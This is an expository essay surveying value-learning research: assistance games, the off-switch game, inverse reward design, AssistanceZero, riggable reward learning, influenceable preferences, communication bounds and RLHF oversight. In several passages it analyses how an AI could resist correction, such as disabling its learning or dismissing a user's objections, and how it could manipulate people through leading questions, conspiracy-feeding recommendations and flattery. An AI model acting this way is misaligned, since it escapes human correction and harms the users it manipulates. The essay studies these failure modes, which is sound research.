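A car without sensors could in principle drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles if its engineers knew the exact weather, the friction of every stretch of road and the movements of every other car, and calculated each turn of the wheel in advance. In practice, small errors would add up. If the car's heading were off by a tenth of a degree, it would be about a kilometre off course after 600 kilometres. With sensors, it could check its position every 100 metres and correct itself after drifting only 17 centimetres,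 and the engineers wouldn't need to know beforehand what would make it drift.

Control theorists have proved that, for many motion tasks, a controller with sensors can reach its goal safely even if an opponent pushes it in the worst possible way, as long as the opponent's strength is limited. Without sensors, whatever plan the controller follows, some push can usually defeat it.

In ambitious value learning, the function has to settle in advance how the AI should act in every environment, even after new technologies appear or people's values change. This is like programming a car to drive without sensors, which would require predicting the wind. Narrow value learning could act as the sensors by supplying fresh data about what people want. An AI does not need to know today what people will want on another planet in a thousand years if it can ask the people who live there.

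Shah claims that any proposal needs some way to take in information about what people want in radically different circumstances. The feedback doesn't have to be explicit, and the AI doesn't have to consult anyone every few seconds. Simulated people who reflect on their values could provide the information if they have experiences like those of real people. An AI might also ask questions simply because asking is a good way to help. But an AI that has learned only narrow values and acts alone for a long time needs corrections from somewhere, because Ana's subgoals will be different in ten years.

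### Where the analogy breaks down

The obvious design keeps an estimate of the reward function, updates it with human data, and always takes the action with the highest estimated reward. Suppose Ana's AI gives 7 points to taking her to work by tram and 5 to letting her walk, but expects that talking to her tomorrow will make it favour walking. By today's estimate, the conversation will lower the reward by 2 points a day, so the AI has a reason to prevent it. More generally, disabling its own learning system would score well by its current estimate. A car's sensors don't cause this problem because they update the car's estimate of where it is without changing where it should go.

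Shah hopes the goals can come from the person instead. Ana and the AI would then pursue them effectively together, and the AI would have no fixed goal of its own to protect. One approach is to make the AI uncertain about the reward function.

People may also be unable to understand what they are supposed to judge. Shah is fairly optimistic about this because, if the remaining questions are too hard for anyone to answer, people have probably already settled the simpler ones, including how to avoid extinction. AI tools could also help people with the hard questions, and later technologies might even improve human thinking. The argument about better tools seems stronger. When a question is hard because the values involved are subtle, a wrong answer may be tolerable. But a plan can also be hard to judge because it is too long or technical to follow, and it may contain something that anyone would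 reject if they saw it.

The last difficulty is that the engineers know the car should go to Los Angeles, but nobody knows the equivalent destination for human values. Feedback can keep an AI close to what people ask for now, but people are still finding out what they want, and an AI that supplies much of their information will affect what they find. Shah accepts that somebody would have to manage this process too.

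### Assistance games

An AI that is unsure what people want, and believes that they know more about it than it does, has a reason to keep listening. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) turns this idea into a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an *assistance game*. Both players act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, but both players know how likely each possible value was at the start. They try to maximise

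$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t;\theta)\right]$$

where *a*ᴴ is the human's action, *a*ᴿ the robot's, and γ the discount rate. Because they share the reward, the human benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, without anybody having to add these as separate goals.

Suppose Ana wants to make soup, and her kitchen robot knows only that she wants either soup or salad. The tomatoes are closest to her, but both dishes need them. If she takes out the stock first, the robot can infer that she wants soup and start heating a pan. If she were cooking alone, she would have no reason to get the stock before the tomatoes. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a much faster way to solve cooperative games like this one. Their method is still optimal, and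 it doesn't require assuming that the human is rational. In the larger problems they could then solve, the human taught through actions, and the robot achieved more for the human by interpreting those actions as teaching.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simpler model, the *off-switch game*, to show why such a robot might let people stop it. The robot can act, do nothing, or propose the action and let the human decide. If *U* is the action's value to the human, who knows it and allows the action only when *U* is positive, then

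$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

so asking is at least as good as either alternative. Say Ana's AI is considering booking her a trip, which would be worth 10 points if she likes it and −20 if she doesn't.

| Probability that Ana would like the trip | Book without asking | Ask, if Ana always answers correctly | Ask, if 20% of her answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 3.2 |
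| 90% | 7 | 9 | 6.8 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 7.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

The advantage of asking Ana disappears as the AI becomes certain. If she sometimes gives the wrong answer, asking becomes a disadvantage well before that, and an AI that is 90% confident will do better on average to book the trip without consulting her. This is reasonable if its confidence is justified. But if its mistake model treats her complaints about travelling as a meaningless habit, the AI may become 99% confident for bad reasons and then dismiss her objections as part of the same habit.

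Shah's point that an AI with all possible evidence ends up maximising a single averaged function also applies here. According to *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, most researchers do not expect uncertainty to solve the problems this causes, and value it for other reasons. The table suggests that these problems can begin much earlier, because an AI stops listening once it expects the drawbacks of getting more evidence to outweigh the benefits.

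The best reply is that there will always be new evidence, because people and their circumstances keep changing. But in the standard assistance game, θ is fixed at the start. A robot built on this assumption will treat a real change of mind as a mistake, or as late evidence of what the person wanted all along. Shah still sees assistance games as a step away from explicit utility maximisers, because the human and the robot maximise expected utility *together* and the robot need not contain an explicit utility function of its own.

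### A written reward function as evidence

*Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, applies the same kind of uncertainty to reward functions that people write by hand. Designers usually write a reward function with particular environments in mind. The method takes what they wrote as evidence of what they wanted in *those* environments, and not as an instruction for everywhere else. If *R̃* is the reward function they wrote, *R*\* the one they intended and *M̃* the environment they had in mind, then

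$$P(R^* \mid \tilde R, \tilde M) \;\propto\; P(\tilde R \mid R^*, \tilde M)\,P(R^*)$$

The method assumes that designers are more likely to write a function if maximising it in *M̃* would give good results by their real standards.

In the standard example, designers want a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Their maps contain no lava, so they don't mention it, and their reward function gives it 0 points. The robot then goes to a place where the shortest route crosses lava. If it took the function literally, it would go straight across. With inverse reward design, it infers that the designers would have written the same function whatever they thought of lava, because their maps had none.

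The robot can recognise this and still act unsafely. Suppose crossing the lava could be worth −10, 0 or +10 points, each equally likely, and a detour loses 2 points. The average value of crossing is 0, so a robot that maximises the average still crosses. It takes the detour only if it is cautious, for example if it judges each route by the lowest value that any remaining function gives it, and so compares −10 with −2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined their method with this kind of cautious planning. If the old maps had no bridges, the same caution would keep the robot off a good bridge until somebody told it that bridges were fine.

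### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with about ten possible goals, such as which gemstones to collect. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) solved one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In this game, an assistant helps a player build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubes. Only the player sees the blueprint of the finished house. Each of the 1,100 positions in the grid can hold one of ten types of block, including air. Placing or breaking the right block earns 1 point, and placing or breaking a wrong one loses 1. The tests used houses that were not in the training set.

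Even after several adjustments, the best assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm built only 7% of the house. Most of an untrained assistant's guesses are wrong, so the algorithm quickly learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from acting on it. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next. During training, the system uses these predictions to search through possible plans, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess and Go. In the same test, AssistanceZero's assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the number of actions the player took from 200 to 158.

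The players in these tests were simulated, so Laidlaw and colleagues also needed a good model of how people build. They compared eight models with recordings of five people. Two models assumed that people choose nearly optimally, and one of these was roughly Boltzmann-rational. Both finished at least 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%, and both predicted individual actions poorly. Models that imitated people predicted individual actions well, but small errors accumulated, and after 20 minutes these models had finished at most 71%, compared with 95% for real people. A model that combined imitation with planning matched people best.

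Laidlaw and colleagues used that mixture as the simulated player when they compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like today's language models. One predicts what the player will do next and does it for them, like an autocomplete tool. The other starts from the same predictions, then learns to imitate an expert human assistant.

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated player | Share of the house built by the assistant |
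|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation of a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study with real players, each person built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order. They rated the helpfulness of the three assistants at 1.7, 3.1 and 4.0 out of 5. Players needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and they were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

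The experiment is good evidence that feedback can guide an AI to one goal among an enormous number of possibilities. Picking out one of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses takes about 1,300 bits of information, but players didn't have to supply all of it, because real houses follow patterns that the assistant had learned. The game doesn't test Shah's last difficulty, because the player has a complete blueprint that never changes and the assistant can't persuade the player to want a smaller house.

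Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would try to help over a whole conversation, and another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would then have an incentive to ask clarifying questions, and less incentive to deceive the user, because its reward would not depend on the user's satisfaction. But it would have an incentive to satisfy the judge, so the judge would need the right criteria for a completed task.

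### Learning processes that an AI can rig

An AI that learns its reward function while acting on it may be able to affect what it learns. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) write that such an AI might manipulate the learning process in one direction, refuse to learn, or "learn" facts it already knows. It might also make decisions that are worse than an available alternative according to every reward function it is considering.

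Suppose an AI will serve Ana cake or salad, depending on what it learns from asking her. Cake is easy to make well, so the AI would earn 10 points for serving it if she wants cake, but only 4 for serving salad if she wants salad. If it asks a neutral question, she is equally likely to say either, so it expects 7 points. If it asks a leading question, she says "cake" 90% of the time, so it expects 9.4. An AI that adopts whichever reward function matches her answer will therefore ask the leading question. It would even give up a point to do so, since 8.4 is still more than 7.

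Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *unriggable* if the AI can't steer it towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy. A stronger property is being *uninfluenceable*, which means that the process works by learning facts about the environment. Suppose Ana's taste is such a fact, and the AI starts out thinking she is equally likely to want cake or salad. Suppose also that everyone who wants cake answers "cake" to the leading question, and so do 80% of those who want salad. If the AI hears "cake", it should raise the probability that she wants cake only from 50% to 56%. If it hears "salad", it should lower that probability to zero. Weighted by how likely each answer is, the average is still 50%, so the AI can't expect to move its own beliefs towards cake by asking the leading question. It also expects only 5.4 points from asking it, because it will often serve the wrong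 dish, so it now prefers the neutral question.

Armstrong and colleagues proved that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the reverse holds if the set of possible environments is large enough. An uninfluenceable process is an attractive solution wherever there is a fact to learn. But designers still have to choose which fact to use, and the solution is harder to apply if asking the question, or living with the AI for a year, really changes what Ana wants.

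### Preferences that the AI changes

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a case in which a person's state of mind determines their reward function, and the AI's actions can change that state of mind. Versions of the same person in different states of mind may then disagree about the best policy.

In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. In his natural state, he counts this as −100 points. Once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he counts each further one as +100. If the AI adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, showing him the theories for *H* steps earns

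$$-100 + 100(H-1)$$

points, which is positive whenever *H* is more than 2. The AI will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist, although he objected at the start. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have an objective much like this one, because they add up clicks from users whose tastes they are changing.

Using only Bob's initial preferences would protect him here, but if he already believed the theories, this approach would keep him believing them even after he began to doubt. Collecting new feedback at intervals may not help, since by then he may ask for more of the same. An AI that follows someone's initial preferences can also change those preferences. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition will push him into a life he turns out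 to hate, and keep him there.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found a serious weakness in each.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Rewards the AI for making people easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end | Allows any influence that leaves them satisfied |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences or lead to later misery |
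| Natural shifts | That of the person they would have become without the AI | Can still cause harmful influence, and gives up on helping people improve their preferences beyond that |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not affect how their preferences develop | May allow little except doing nothing |
| Myopic | The person's now, ignoring the future | Less capable, and can still influence people |
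| Privileged | That of one chosen version of the person | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Unambiguously desirable | That of every version the person could become, each of which must do at least as well as without the AI | Often allows only doing nothing |

Coherent extrapolated volition is an example of the privileged objective. The last objective in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It selects a policy that every version of Bob considers at least as good as doing nothing, and that can't be made better for one version without becoming worse for another. In the conspiracy example, doing nothing is the only policy that qualifies.

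Changing how far ahead the AI plans doesn't solve the problem either. An AI that plans further ahead has time for more kinds of influence and time to benefit from them. But an AI that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait every time, because it ignores the trust it will lose later.

Although these results depend on examples designed to cause trouble, a single counterexample is enough to show that an objective isn't safe in every environment, which is the standard for ambitious value learning. More importantly, the mathematics can't distinguish legitimate influence from illegitimate influence. If the AI nags Bob into swimming lessons that he hates at first and later values, most people would approve, yet the numbers can be the same as in the original example. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people often help each other in acceptable ways without a theory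 of whose preferences count. They also note that their model has no direct way to express what Bob thinks about having his preferences changed, which most people would probably want to ask him.

### How much communication agreement takes

Even with fixed preferences and honest answers, feedback takes time. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proved a lower bound on how much information people and AIs have to exchange. There are *N* participants and *M* objectives, such as honesty or privacy, each of which gives every possible situation a score between 0 and 1. The participants exchange messages until, with high probability, their expected scores for each objective differ by at most ε. In the worst case, this takes at least

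$$\Omega\!\left(M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)\right)$$

bits, where Ω means "at least a constant times". Nayebi makes generous assumptions. The participants are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and send their messages without noise or deceit, although they may start with different beliefs. Less capable participants could only find agreement harder.

This bound alone doesn't establish Nayebi's conclusion that encoding "all human values" is intractable. With 100 participants, ten objectives and a tolerance of a thousandth, the formula gives about a million bits times the constant. A million bits is 125 kilobytes, less than the text of a short novel. The *N*² appears because everyone has to agree with everyone else, which is unnecessary if the AIs only have to agree with people. The number of bits becomes impossibly large only if there are exponentially many objectives, for example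 if every situation needs a separate one.

A stronger and more worrying bound applies when each message can change beliefs only by a limited factor and the participants first work out a shared set of starting beliefs in a particular way. The amount of communication needed then also grows with the number of possible situations. If 300 yes-or-no facts describe a situation, there are more possible situations than atoms in the observable universe. Participants who can learn only by sampling need especially many samples to find rare dangers, roughly a billion for one that occurs once in a billion cases. Nayebi infers that some reward hacking (scoring well without doing what people intended) is inevitable in large worlds, and recommends agreeing on a few objectives and testing the most dangerous situations hardest.

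These results describe worst cases, and real values have patterns. The results also give feedback an advantage over a complete function, because people who can correct an AI as they go need to agree only about the situations that come up. Later correction doesn't help with a disaster that nobody can undo, so Nayebi's advice to concentrate on dangerous situations seems right. In related work, Nayebi proposes a small set of objectives that put deferring to people and keeping the off switch working above the task.

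### Specifications that stay open

Spizzirri doubts that any fixed encoding of values will fit the world its use creates, and attributes the problem to *closure*, the moment when a specification stops being revised by the process it governs. For example, an AI might learn to value transparency when this only means explaining its reasoning clearly. If it later becomes able to give clear explanations that don't match how it reached its answers, "transparency" could mean either clarity or accuracy, and the original specification doesn't specify which.

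Spizzirri distinguishes four kinds of closure:

- *Parameter closure*: the model's weights stop changing after training.
- *Objective closure*: the target of its optimisation stays fixed.
- *Oversight closure*: people stop monitoring and correcting it, or do so only as a formality.
- *Conceptual closure*: the categories in which it understands values stay fixed.

A system counts as closed if its objective and concepts are fixed, even if its weights keep changing. Assistance games are closed by this standard because the robot can learn which reward function a person has but can't revise the list of possible functions or the terms in which it describes the world. Retraining on new feedback doesn't make a system open either, since in Spizzirri's view it replaces one static snapshot with a newer one.

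An open system would revise its concepts as well as its conclusions by interacting with people, experiencing the consequences of its actions and taking part in moral discussion. Spizzirri compares this to a child's moral development, which adults can observe and correct. He doesn't think ordinary tools need this openness. A bounded system that people monitor can work well with a closed specification, and the danger comes from autonomous systems that change the world faster than anyone updates them.

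Spizzirri's diagnosis is more convincing than his remedy. Nobody has built such a system, and he leaves the design and tests to later papers. An AI whose values develop through its dealings with people can also influence that development, which is what Armstrong and colleagues warned about. Spizzirri acknowledges that the process might be open to manipulation or settle on the wrong goals, but argues that observers could detect this as it happened. Adults can do this with children partly because they understand more than children do. Spizzirri also leaves open whether the rules for monitoring an open system would become closed.

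### Oversight in the laboratories

AI companies rely heavily on continuing oversight, but much of it takes effect between versions of a model. In the usual method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare a model's answers. The company trains a reward model on these comparisons, then optimises the language model against it. The language model is released with fixed weights, and new ratings influence a later version. Users can correct the model during a conversation, but this doesn't change its weights. Spizzirri counts RLHF as repeated closure and thinks it works to the extent that companies update often enough. Companies revise written principles in a similar cycle.

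Human feedback has the weaknesses that the theory predicts. Carroll and colleagues compare RLHF to their "final" objective, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to users' short-term reactions. Laidlaw and colleagues add that RLHF comparisons usually cover only the last message in a conversation, so training gives a model little incentive to ask a question that would help it later.

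The withdrawal also shows continuing oversight working as Shah's analogy suggests, since people could correct the error without having foreseen it. But flattery is easy to notice, and a new version can undo it. When an AI agent takes thousands of actions between human checks, people have fewer chances to notice mistakes, and some of those actions may be irreversible.
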